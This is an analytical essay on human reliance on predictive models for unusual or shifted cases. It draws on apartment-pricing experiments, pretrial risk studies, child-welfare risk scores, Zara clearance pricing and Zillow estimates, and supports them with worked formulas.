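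People who see only unusual cases can do well with one fixed adjustment. If they come fairly close to the best prediction, people who see a mixture of usual and unusual cases can probably adjust for an unusual case too. They seem to have trouble changing the adjustment from one case to the next.

Comparing people's predictions with the optimal prediction, rather than with the outcome, helps researchers avoid mistaking luck for skill. An apartment may sell for far more than anyone could have expected, which would make a person who wrongly adjusted a prediction upward look skilful. But researchers must know the optimal prediction, which is hard to establish for real apartments with three bathrooms.

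The 143% to 176% increase in error depends on the cases and the comparison groups, so it doesn't measure how badly people handle unusual cases in general. In the illustration above, the extra error is proportional to the gap between the two right adjustments. The same extra error is also a larger percentage increase when the comparison groups are more accurate. The result doesn't contradict the first claim, because people who differentiate too little may still differentiate somewhat.

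The apartment experiments fit this account reasonably well. In Experiment 1, two of the 22 apartments that participants saw with a model were unusual, close to the 10% in the second row of the table, and participants took too little off the model's prices for them. The right adjustments for typical and unusual apartments differed even more than in the illustration, because they had opposite signs. The model's prices for the twenty typical apartments were on average about $54,000 too low, while its price for the one-bedroom with two bathrooms was $541,000 too high. Someone who had learned a single adjustment from the typical apartments would have raised that price further.

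However, anchoring or ignorance of Manhattan prices would also make people correct too little. Carrying over an adjustment from typical cases can't by itself explain why people who saw the formula corrected less than people with a black box, since the model made the same errors for both groups.

### The middle of the range

If people often fail to notice that a case is unusual, moderately unusual cases might be the worst. A model can be badly wrong about such a case, but nothing in the listing looks strange enough to make people doubt the model's prediction. The model's error is larger on a very unusual case, but people are more likely to notice the error. None of the experiments described so far tests this hypothesis directly.

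The one-bedroom apartments show why it is plausible that people correct more when the case is more unusual. The model's price per square foot is between $1,072 and $1,386 for the twenty typical apartments. It is $1,587 for the one with two bathrooms, only 14% above the highest typical figure, although the model overpriced that apartment by 83%. It is $2,088 and $3,257 for the two with three bathrooms. Someone who never thought about bathrooms might still balk at $3,257 per square foot, but the error at $1,587 would be easy to miss.

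Collins distinguishes between adjusting a model's answer and deferring to it. People who adjust the answer could make gradually larger corrections as a case becomes more unusual. People who defer by default would correct nothing until the case looked odd enough, then make a large correction, so the uncorrected error would grow up to that point and then fall.

For the middle to be worst, people who notice the oddity must also remove most of the error. Let n be the share of people who notice and c the share of the error that they remove. The average remaining error is then

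remaining error = model's error × (1 − n × c)

The table applies this to four cases, with invented errors and rates of noticing:

| Model's error | Share of people who notice | Remaining error if they remove 90% | Remaining error if they remove a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | $91,000 | $97,000 |
| $300,000 | 20% | $246,000 | $280,000 |
| $500,000 | 80% | $140,000 | $367,000 |
| $700,000 | 95% | $102,000 | $478,000 |

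If people who notice the error correct nearly all of it, the second case is the most dangerous, but if they remove only a third of it, the most unusual case is still the worst.

In the apartment results, people removed closer to a third of the error. In Experiment 4, people who read the message about the layout took $210,000 to $260,000 off prices that included $700,000 for the extra bathrooms. That is 30% to 37% of the excess, if nearly all of them noticed the layout after reading the message and if those bathrooms are worth little. So for members of the public pricing apartments, the most extreme cases are probably the most harmful individually. An estate agent who knows what such apartments sell for might remove nearly all of the error after noticing it, and for that person moderately unusual cases could well be more harmful.

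Moderately unusual cases are also more common than extreme ones, so they can do more total harm even if each extreme case is worse. The apartment with two bathrooms came from real sales, whereas the researchers had to invent the ones with three. Suppose that 2% of apartments are like the second row of the table and 0.1% are like the last. If people remove a third of the error, the remaining error, averaged over all apartments priced, is $5,600 from the moderately unusual apartments and $478 from the extreme ones.

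Evidence from other settings is only loosely relevant. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) argues for measuring people's performance separately with strong, mediocre and poor AI predictions, since a single average can hide where the harm occurs. In an interview that MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, published in November 2025, a researcher describes an experiment in which AI help made people more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. The harm occurred in the middle of the AI's confidence range, but that range doesn't measure how unusual a case is, since a model can be fully confident about an unusual apartment.

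The third experiment in *Warnings and Endorsements* comes closest to studying moderately unusual cases. It includes "fringeliers", cases with features slightly outside the range of the training data. It was designed to test whether warnings still work on such cases, not whether people without warnings do worst on them.

A direct test would use one-bedroom apartments of the same size with one to three bathrooms, in steps of a half, and give the model to only half of the participants. If the hypothesis is right, the extra error among those with the model should rise and then fall as the number of bathrooms increases. Asking participants how confident they are in each prediction would show whether the fall begins where they start to doubt the model.

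## When many cases differ from the training data

A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms stands out among ordinary listings, but a model can also fail on a large group of cases that all look normal. Suppose a court uses a model to predict whether defendants will break the terms of their release before trial. The training data include nobody under 25, and the court then starts using the model for defendants aged 18 to 24. A 20-year-old with one previous arrest looks ordinary, and the next four people on the list are about the same age. Nothing in their files would make anyone doubt the model's predictions.

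### Why a shifted group gives fewer cues

Anyone familiar with homes can tell when an apartment has an unusual number of bathrooms for its number of bedrooms. But people can tell that a defendant's age is unusual for the model only if they know which ages the training data cover, and a defendant's file doesn't include that information.

A simple software check of each feature's range has the opposite difficulty, because it misses the one-bedroom with two bathrooms but would flag every defendant under 25.

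People also judge whether a case is odd by comparing it with others. Participants in the apartment experiments saw the three-bathroom apartment after many ordinary ones. In a shifted group, the neighbouring cases are shifted too, so each one looks normal.

Sometimes no single case is outside the training data at all. Under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes, a model can become less accurate overall just because the cases it handles badly become more common. Suppose a model is right about 68% of defendants aged 25 and over and 55% of younger ones. If s is the share of young defendants, then

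overall accuracy = (1 − s) × 68% + s × 55%

The model is right for 68% of defendants aged 25 and over and 55% of younger defendants. Its overall accuracy is 66.7% when 10% of defendants are under 25, and falls to 60.2% when 60% are, even though its accuracy within each age group stays the same. If the developers tested it only on the older group, the accuracy they reported would be 13 percentage points too high for a court that used it only for younger defendants.

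*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested whether laypeople's trust in a model depends on its stated accuracy on held-out data and on the accuracy they observe in practice. According to Liu and colleagues, it found that both can matter. An accuracy figure measured on the wrong group of cases could therefore make people trust a model too much.

Outcomes would eventually reveal the drop, but slowly. If accuracy were 55% instead of the advertised 68%, a user would need to see the outcomes of about 55 cases to have an even chance of getting a result at least two standard errors below 68%. Some outcomes also take years to arrive. One of the data sets described below records whether people reoffend within two years.

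Errors in prices may be easier to learn from, because the errors on a shifted group can be all too high or all too low. If a model overprices every apartment in a new neighbourhood by about $200,000, people could notice the error after a handful of sales and correct most of it with one fixed discount. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that people who saw only unusual cases adjusted a model's predictions better than people who saw a mixture. Someone who knows that a shift has happened might therefore find a shifted group easier to correct than scattered unusual cases.

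### Splitting defendants by age

Liu and colleagues deliberately created groups of cases that differ from the training data, using three data sets. Two are tables of defendants with seven features per person, including age, race and criminal record. The first covers 40,551 American defendants released before trial, and the task is to predict whether they will miss a court date or be arrested again. The second, COMPAS, covers 7,214 defendants, and the task is to predict whether they will reoffend within two years. The third data set contains 205,360 online biographies, and the task is to tell whether each person is a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

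For each data set, the researchers trained a linear model on cases from one side of a boundary and tested it on cases from both sides. The boundary was age 25 for the pretrial data and 26 for COMPAS, and they left the younger defendants out of training. For the biographies, the boundary was 281 characters, and they left out the shorter ones. None of the test cases were used in training, but the familiar ones came from the same side of the boundary as the training data.

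The researchers recruited 1,296 people per task on Mechanical Turk and put 216 in each of six groups. One group had no help from the model. The other five trained on five or six examples, with either highlighted features or an interactive display that let them change a feature and see whether the prediction changed. During the test, only three of these five groups saw the model's predictions. Everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases, all chosen at random.

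Here is how often the group without help was right, compared with the model on the same cases:

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The researchers balanced the outcomes in the two defendant tasks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Neither the model nor the people did much better than that on young defendants.

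On familiar cases, all six groups were significantly less accurate than the model in every task. On young defendants in the pretrial data, four of the six groups were slightly more accurate than the model, as was one group in COMPAS. None of these five differences was significant. Only two of the five groups could see a prediction while deciding, and one of the other three had no help at all. These results are weak evidence that people and a model together do better than the model alone on unfamiliar cases.

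People came closer to the model's accuracy on unfamiliar cases, and this result is statistically solid in nearly every group. But this can happen without people catching any of the model's errors, if the model's accuracy falls more than theirs. In the pretrial data, the accuracy of people without help fell by 5.0 points on unfamiliar cases and the model's fell by 13.4, so people went from 7.5 points behind the model to 0.9 points ahead.

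### How much of the drop came from age

The researchers chose their cases in a way that made the model's drop in accuracy look larger than it usually is. They wanted a clear gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar cases, so that people might behave differently on each. Of the boundaries they tried between the two, they chose the one with the largest gap. They then drew 180 cases of each kind five times, using different random seeds, and kept the draw with the largest gap.

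On the full test set for the pretrial data, the model's accuracy differed by 2.6 points between older and younger defendants. In the draw the researchers kept, the gap was at least 10 points. They acknowledge that the older defendants in this draw were easier for the model than usual.

Chance could account for most of the difference. With 180 defendants on each side, the gap in a random draw has a standard error of about 5.1 points. The largest of five such gaps will be about 1.16 standard errors above the true one on average, so we would expect

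2.6 + 1.16 × 5.1 = 8.5 points

The experiment therefore used older defendants on whom the model happened to do well and younger ones on whom it happened to do badly. This selection makes people look worse relative to the model on familiar cases and better on unfamiliar ones. It is reasonable for studying how people react when a model fails on a group, but not for estimating how much people would improve a model's predictions in a real court that started to handle younger defendants.

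### Agreement with wrong predictions

The selection matters less for how often people agreed with the model's wrong predictions, because it changed the number of those predictions on each side but had no obvious effect on how tempting each one was to accept.

In the pretrial data, all six groups agreed with wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones (p < 0.001). In the COMPAS data, three of the six did. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people may be better at spotting a model's mistakes on cases unlike its training data, and that people seem to recognise its predictions are more likely to be wrong there.

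However, in COMPAS, two of the three groups that showed the pattern made their decisions without seeing the model's predictions. People can't distrust a prediction they haven't seen, so something else must lower the agreement.

The published accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of its size. Take the group without help in the pretrial data. Let g be the share of the model's correct predictions that these people happened to match, and h the share of its wrong predictions that they matched. There are only two possible answers, so a person who doesn't match a wrong prediction is right. Therefore

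people's accuracy = model's accuracy × g + (1 − model's accuracy) × (1 − h)

For older defendants, 0.609 = 0.684g + 0.316(1 − h), where g is the rate of agreement with correct predictions and h is the rate of agreement with wrong ones. Liu and colleagues found little difference between the two rates for this group. If they are equal, both are about 0.80. For younger defendants, overall agreement was about 10 points lower, at 70%. Together with the accuracy figures, this gives g ≈ 0.74 and h ≈ 0.66.

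So people who never saw the model would have matched about 80% of its mistakes on older defendants and 66% of those on younger ones. The estimate could be off by several points, but a drop of this kind can occur without anyone noticing the model's mistakes. Young people have had less time to build up a criminal record, and both the participants and the model relied heavily on records. With less information to use, their answers may have matched less often.

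To find out whether people trust the model less on young defendants, we need to subtract this coincidental agreement from the agreement of people who saw the predictions. The difference is the effect of the wrong predictions, and if it is smaller for young defendants, people are discounting the model there. Suppose that seeing the predictions raises agreement with wrong ones from 80% to 86% for older defendants and from 66% to 72% for younger ones (invented figures, apart from the two estimates above). The effect is six points in both groups, so the lower agreement for younger defendants would not show that people trust the model less on them.

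Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they do report that the model's predictions led people into errors. In the pretrial data, the model had no training data on young defendants. For these defendants, all three groups that saw the predictions agreed with wrong ones significantly more often than the group that decided without them.

### Little sign that people noticed the shift

The interactive display let people change a defendant's age with a slider and see whether the prediction changed. But people who had this display during the test agreed with wrong predictions about as often as people who saw only highlighted features. In the pretrial data, they agreed with wrong predictions the most often of all six groups, for both young and older defendants. They also rated the help as more useful.

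Changing the age with the slider shows how the formula uses age, but not that the formula comes from a table with nobody under 25, so a person could use the slider for an hour and still not learn about the shift.

Before the main experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 15 students to think aloud while using the model. The students disagreed with it mostly when an explanation clashed with their intuitions. One thought a drug offence was minor and rejected the model's prediction that the defendant would break the terms of release. Another couldn't see why a violent offence should make a violation less likely. Most students looked at previous arrests, convictions, missed court dates and the type of offence. The researchers don't report any student disagreeing because the model had no data on the defendant's age group.

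As Liu and colleagues describe their procedure, it didn't tell participants about the missing age group either. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, also studied reliance under covariate shift. Liu and colleagues say that this study, which appeared at about the same time as theirs, investigated people who were aware of the shift. Someone who knows about a shift only has to decide what to do about it, while a court official who has never heard that the training data stop at 25 has to discover that first.

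### The opposite pattern for biographies

With the biographies, by contrast, people agreed with the model slightly more often on the short, unfamiliar ones, although it was less accurate on them. The difference was usually within 2 percentage points and was significant in only one group. Five of the six groups agreed with correct predictions significantly more often on short biographies, but for wrong predictions, only the group without help showed a significant difference between short and long ones.

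Liu and colleagues attribute this to people's confidence. People feel able to tell a surgeon from a teacher, especially from a long biography, so they overrule the model even when it is right. When the biography is short, they are unsure and turn to the model. Judging defendants is hard for everyone, however, and people may be most useful there when they recognise obvious mistakes.

This is plausible for people who saw the predictions. But agreement with correct predictions also rose significantly in two groups that didn't see them during the test (p < 0.001 in both), one of which had never had any help from the model. Neither group had a prediction to overrule on the long biographies or to rely on for the short ones.

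A simpler explanation for these two groups is that short biographies were easier for people. Without help, people got 68.4% of the short ones right and 63.5% of the long ones. The more often people are right, the more often they match a model's correct answers. Perhaps the person's job comes up sooner in a short biography, though the experiment doesn't test why. People's confidence may also have contributed in the groups that saw predictions, but we would again need to compare the pull on each side to know.

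The results show that a case can be unfamiliar to the model without being difficult for people. Young defendants were difficult for both, while short biographies were harder for the model and easier for people. Whether people can make up for a model's weakness on a new group depends partly on whether they find that group difficult too.

### Judging a model by agreement

Users who don't know how accurate a model is may judge it by comparing its answers with their own. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested this with data from real speed dates. Participants read 22 facts about a person and their date, predicted whether the person would want to see their date again, saw a model's prediction, and gave a final answer.

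The researchers wanted to vary how often the model agreed with people without changing how accurate it was. From a pilot with 315 people, they picked 20 cases on which people felt sure of their answers and at least 80% of them gave the same answer. The majority was right about 14 of these cases and wrong about six. The researchers then set the predictions by hand. These are the numbers of correct predictions for two of their three models:

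| Cases where people feel sure | Model that always agrees with the majority | Model that agrees on 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 that most people get right | 14 | 8 |
| 6 that most people get wrong | 0 | 6 |
| Total correct | 14 (70%) | 14 (70%) |

The third model agreed on 70% of the cases and was 70% accurate. After the 20 cases, all 301 participants judged ten more that people tend to feel unsure about. All three models made the same predictions on these ten. Participants never received feedback on accuracy.

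When people's first answers differed from the model's, they switched to its answer more often if it had agreed with them more on earlier cases (F(2,298) = 5.24, p = 0.006). The difference between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement was about half a standard deviation. People also thought the model was more accurate when it had agreed with them more, although it wasn't. Those who had seen more agreement followed the model more whether its predictions on the last ten cases were right or wrong.

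The model that agreed with people on 40% of cases would have been more useful in one respect, because it was right about all six cases that most people confidently got wrong. But people couldn't tell these disagreements from the ones where the model was wrong, so both led them to give it less weight.

In a second experiment, with 466 new participants, Lu and Yin told people after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. People who were told 80% relied on the model more (p < 0.001 for agreement with its predictions), and how often the model had agreed with them no longer had a clear effect. An accuracy figure seems to replace people's own impression of the model. This helps when the figure applies to the new cases. If it comes from a different kind of case, people may rely on a precise but outdated figure instead of their own impression, which is rough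 but current.

The third experiment varied whether people felt sure or unsure on the cases where they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing on cases where they felt sure made people rely on the model less if they also felt sure on most of the cases where they agreed with it, but had no significant effect if they felt unsure on most of those cases. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel they lack expertise may therefore not be alarmed enough when a model's prediction contradicts something they are sure of. This result is less secure than the others because the researchers analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with the model on at most eight of twelve cases. They did this because the groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, but dropping people because of how they answered can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

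### How trust could carry over

These findings suggest how a user could come to trust a model on a group missing from its training data. Suppose an official has used the pretrial model for a year, only for defendants over 25. Its predictions match her judgment in nearly all the cases that seem obvious to her, such as a man who has missed four court dates, so she decides that it is good. Then the court starts sending her 19-year-olds with almost no record. She is less sure about them, so she relies on the model more. She won't learn the outcomes for months, and until then nothing contradicts her opinion of the model.

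Lu and Yin provide evidence for most of these steps, including the move from cases where people feel sure to cases where they don't. But they did not change the population. All their cases came from the same speed-dating data, and the model was 70% accurate on both sets in the first experiment. They discuss the risk that people will generalise from one kind of data to another, and suggest tutorials about it, but it is still a hypothesis that people do this.

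The apartment figures show what such a habit could cost. On typical apartments, the best weight on the model was about 0.80. Now suppose that a person who uses this weight moves to a group of apartments on which the model's typical error is $400,000 (an invented figure), while the person's own is still $331,000, the average for people without a model. If their errors are independent and the person's estimates are neither too high nor too low on average, a blend with weight w on the model has a typical error of

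√(w² × 400,000² + (1 − w)² × 331,000²)

For the new group of apartments, the best weight to give the model's predictions is 0.41, which results in an error of about $255,000. A person who keeps the old weight of 0.80 has an error of about $327,000, only slightly below the $331,000 of someone who has no model. The model is still useful for the new apartments, but a person who keeps the old weight loses nearly all of that benefit.

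The data from Liu and colleagues suggest that whether a user could notice more frequent disagreement with the model depends on the task. In the pretrial data, agreement fell by about 10 points for young defendants, and the model was worse on them, so a user who counted disagreements would have had a reason to be careful. With the biographies, the model's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 76.6% while agreement stayed about the same or rose slightly, so a user who judged the model by agreement would have had no reason to trust it less.

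## People who use models in their work

The participants in the apartment experiments were members of the public who were paid a flat fee and knew nothing about an apartment beyond its listing. Someone who uses a model at work may have handled thousands of similar cases, may face consequences for a bad decision, and often has information that isn't in the model's inputs. Any of these differences could make errors easier to catch.

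In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of knowledge that a model lacks. A formula based on a professor's past habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The formula takes no account of broken legs, which are too rare to matter in its data, so someone who knows about the injury should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home. Psychologists now use "broken leg" for any rare fact outside a model that justifies overriding it.

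According to the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling in Bishop and Trout's *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, formulas for social prediction are at least as reliable as human experts, and typically more reliable, when both use the same evidence. One formula they mention predicts 83% of the variance in the auction price of mature Bordeaux and did better than expert wine tasters. The rule doesn't apply when a person knows about a "broken leg", an unusual fact that the formula leaves out, because the person then has more evidence than the formula uses.

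The one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is only partly a "broken leg" case, in which a person knows a relevant fact that the model leaves out. Only the two-feature model leaves out the number of bedrooms. To override the eight-feature model, a person has to know that it handles this combination of bedrooms and bathrooms badly, which is harder than knowing that it leaves out a fact.

### Seeing broken legs too often

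The standard objection to letting people override formulas is that they see too many exceptions, known as "broken legs". A loan officer may think an applicant's recent move makes the case an exception, when moving predicts little or the formula already accounts for it.

A simple calculation shows how costly this can be. Suppose that a model makes yes/no predictions and that a share r of cases involve a real broken leg. The model is always wrong about those and right about a share a of the others. A person reverses the prediction for every real broken leg, but also for a share f of the other cases, picked no better than at random. The real broken legs raise accuracy by r, and the imagined ones lower it by (1 − r) × f × (2a − 1). Overriding therefore pays only if

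f < r / [(1 − r) × (2a − 1)]

If 2% of cases are real exceptions ("broken legs") and the model is right about 80% of the others, a person who catches every exception still does more harm than good by reversing more than about 3.4% of the ordinary predictions. If the model is right about only 55% of the others, as it was for young defendants in the pretrial experiment, the limit rises to about 20%.

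Defenders of human discretion reply that some people choose their overrides well enough to beat this limit. Whether they do depends on the people and the model. This is hard to study because researchers rarely know which predictions a model in use got wrong for reasons its users could have discovered. A software fault in an American county allowed researchers to identify such predictions.

### Call screeners and a faulty risk score

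*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving screeners a risk score from 1 to 20, based on two models. One model estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, and the other estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. The screener sees the highest score that any child on the call gets from either model.

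A placement score of 18 or more adds the label "mandatory screen-in", but a screener can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones that screeners had seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far apart. The original scores were sometimes wrong because live database queries returned zeros for values that were not zero. The model could therefore score a family with a long history of contact with the authorities as if it had none. Other inputs differed because the facts changed as a case developed, for example when the county identified a different person as the perpetrator.

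The screeners did use the tool. Before they had it, they sent 58% of the families who would have received the mandatory label to be investigated, and afterwards they sent 71%. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has the capacity for.

They also followed wrong scores less often than right ones. They investigated 66% of families with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those labeled by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the rate for correct labels must have been somewhat higher. If, hypothetically, one label in five was wrong, the rate for correct labels would have been about 68%.

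The pattern was stronger for scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. Screeners investigated families who should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners corrected little for scores that were too high, except in the highest group.

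One possible reason for the asymmetry is that a score that is too low is often missing information a screener can find, such as an earlier report about the same child. To catch a score that is too high, the screener has to notice that something is absent. Screeners may also fear leaving a child in danger more than investigating a family needlessly. The direction may differ in other jobs. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to follow mistakenly light recommendations for violent offences but discounted mistakenly heavy ones.

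The screeners had much more than the score to go on. They heard the call, had experience of deciding without a score, and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history when the model received false zeros. The tool did not explain its scores or show its inputs, so screeners could not have spotted the zeros there.

A screener can correct a model's score without noticing that it is wrong. Suppose a screener averages the displayed score with their own assessment on the same scale, and their assessment always equals the correct score. Two families both have a displayed score of 12, which is correct for the first family, but the second should have had 18. The averages are 12 and 15, so the screener is more likely to investigate the second family, even though they never suspected an error.

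Simple averaging doesn't explain everything, though, because it would lead screeners to investigate fewer high-risk families when the displayed score is too low, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such drop. Screeners apparently investigated high-risk families with falsely low scores more often than they had investigated high-risk families before the tool existed, which is odd if they were ignoring the scores. The fault did not occur at random, so the affected families may have differed in other ways, such as having more alarming calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that a retrospective study can't separate the possible causes.

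The screeners' extra concern about these families seems to have been justified. When social workers visited families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. In a later version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova call such decisions "corrective overrides".

### Price managers at Zara

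Managers at the fashion retailer Zara seem to have chosen less well when to override a model's recommendations. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied software that recommends prices for clearance sales. One manager in each country sets these prices, usually every week. In a pilot in two countries, the software had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' bonuses grew with revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations willingly.

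In the clearance campaign for winter 2010, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores accepted 61.0% of the recommended prices, while managers of franchise countries accepted 46.4%. When managers departed from a recommendation, they usually set a lower price. The median recommended markdown was zero, and the median markdown managers chose was about 20%.

Before they had the software, managers cut a price if the stock seemed likely to outlast the sale. They also merged price categories to have fewer prices to set. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that these habits persisted. In countries with Zara's own stores, each extra week needed to sell the stock was associated with a 2.3% increase in the probability of deviating from the software's recommendation and a 10.8% increase in the size of the deviation. For each extra price to set, the increases were 6.8% and 22.6%. Franchise managers,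 by contrast, showed a weak tendency to follow the software more when they had more prices to set.

The software showed managers how long the stock would take to sell, so this was not private information like a broken leg. They seem to have given it too much weight because they were used to it. People might come to see too many broken legs at work in this way, by treating a familiar warning sign as a reason to override a system designed for a different goal.

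Some of the deviations may have been wise, since a manager might have known about a local festival or a rival's sale. The adherence figures don't show which recommendations were wrong, and, as Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out, they include managers who would have chosen the recommended price anyway. The study compares products by their stock, not by how much they resemble past products, so it can't show whether managers deviated more where the software was least reliable.

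Zara later showed managers the revenue measure that the software maximises, but this did not significantly change adherence. It then added a reference point to help managers judge that measure. Together, the two changes raised franchise managers' adherence by 9.5 percentage points. Managers of Zara's own stores increased theirs only slightly, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Higher adherence helps if the recommendations are good on average, but it could be costly for a product unlike anything the software has priced before.

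### Weighing private information

Even people who have useful private information may use it badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2025), Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong propose that people use naïve advice-weighting, meaning that they average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know something valuable. This resembles how people who saw a mixture of typical and unusual cases corrected both too similarly.

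A small model, simpler than the real task, shows why a constant weight is harmful. Let m be the algorithm's prediction, b the true effect of what only the person knows, and e the error in the person's judgment. If the person's own prediction is m + b + e and the weight on the algorithm is w, the final prediction is

w × m + (1 − w) × (m + b + e) = m + (1 − w) × (b + e)

A person who gives the model's prediction a weight of 0.6 uses only 40% of their private information, and adds 40% of their own error even when they have no private information. Suppose a model prices an apartment at $1.2 million without knowing that it has no kitchen, which lowers its value by $300,000. The person knows this but takes off only $120,000. On the next apartment, the model is exactly right, but the person's own estimate is $100,000 too high, so the final price is $40,000 too high.

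Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. The experiment isolates the problem a professional with private information would face, although the participants were not doing their own jobs.

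In a second experiment, participants' error fell by 25% when they learned which features the algorithm used, even when the algorithm was otherwise a black box. A list of features helps people tell whether the algorithm leaves out a fact they know. The two-feature apartment formula also showed which features the model used but did not help people, perhaps because its weights distracted them.

A third experiment steered people away from averaging and toward using only their private information to decide how much to adjust the algorithm's prediction. This reduced their error by 34%. In the notation above, they should add their best guess of b to m. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people for this adjustment instead of a complete forecast. It argues mathematically that people's random errors then do less damage to the final prediction.

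Specialists can also have trouble combining their knowledge with a model's predictions. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper in which Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's information relative to their own. The radiologists also didn't account for the fact that the AI's predictions already reflected some of what they knew.

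The overlap can matter a great deal. The best weight on the apartment model was 0.80 when a person's errors and the model's errors were independent. If the errors have a correlation of ρ and typical sizes s₁ for the person and s₂ for the model, the best weight is

w = (s₁² − ρs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

With typical errors of $331,000 for the person and $165,000 for the model, the best weight on the model's estimate is 1.00 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The person's estimate then adds nothing on typical apartments, because the model's estimate already contains whatever is useful in it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) propose a theory in which one of the two main influences on whether an AI improves a decision is how much its information adds to what the person already knows.

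### Home sellers and the Zestimate

Home sellers have private information and a large sum at stake. Many can also see a model's price for their home, because the American property website Zillow publishes estimates, called Zestimates, for 104 million homes. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, measured how much Zestimates affect asking prices. They recorded data on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021.

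A seller's asking price may match Zillow's estimate, the Zestimate, just because both reflect what the home is worth. To isolate the Zestimate's effect, Fu and colleagues used three updates to Zillow's algorithm in 2019, which abruptly changed the estimates for most homes. They found that a Zestimate 1% higher before listing raised the asking price by 0.733% on average. When they used only homes listed within about a month of an update, the effect was 0.579%.

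If sellers respond to errors as they do to updates to Zillow's algorithm, a Zestimate that is 10% too high raises the asking price by about 7%. Relying on the Zestimate can still be reasonable, because Zillow makes these updates to improve accuracy and a seller usually can't tell an improvement from an error.

Sellers do seem to use some of their own knowledge when they set asking prices. When Fu and colleagues compared Zestimates with asking prices without using the updates, the relationship was generally weaker for houses. They suggest that some homes get a low Zestimate because they look poor on paper, but have had renovations that Zillow doesn't know about. Sellers of these homes have good reason to ask for more than the estimate.

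The main results do not show whether sellers of atypical homes relied on the Zestimate less. Fu and colleagues give separate figures for houses (0.702%) and condominiums (0.717%), but do not separate unusual homes from typical ones within either group. They also excluded homes with asking or sale prices in the top or bottom 1% for each city. This removes some extreme homes, but a one-bedroom home with three bathrooms and an ordinary price would stay in the data.

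Owners of unusual homes might rely on the Zestimate less, because they realise an algorithm is likely to misjudge such homes, or more, because they have fewer comparable sales to check it against. The data include bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area, so researchers could calculate how unusual each home is for its neighbourhood and test whether the Zestimate has less effect for more unusual homes.

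After a home goes on the market, Zillow updates the Zestimate using the asking price. Buyers may find it reassuring when the two figures agree, even though the Zestimate is partly based on the asking price. Fu and colleagues found that, for a given asking price, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by only 0.081%. This excludes any influence the earlier Zestimate had through the asking price. Their simulations suggest that errors fade over time, because only part of an error carries over at each step, but this doesn't help someone who has already bought the home.

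### What could explain the differences

The table compares the people in these studies with the participants who priced apartments.

| People | Experience | Knowledge outside the model | Stake | Source of the model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment participants | Probably little | Bedrooms, for the two-feature model | Flat fee | Extrapolation |
| Call screeners | Had decided without scores | The call and correct records | A child's safety | Wrong inputs |
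| Zara's managers | Had set prices without the software | Not measured | Bonus based on revenue | Not identified |
| Home sellers | Varied | Condition of the home | Their own money | Not identified |

Incentives don't seem to be enough to make people notice a model's errors. Zara's managers and home sellers both had money at stake, yet the managers still followed old habits and the sellers raised or lowered their prices when an algorithm changed. A large stake should make people look harder at a case, but they may look at the wrong thing. None of these studies varied the stakes, so we can't tell how much the stakes mattered.

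Experience can help or hurt. The screeners had learned from it how to read a family's records, but Zara's managers had learned a rule that kept them from following a better one. Even an expert may have little experience that applies to an unusual case. An estate agent could sell 500 apartments without seeing a one-bedroom with three bathrooms.

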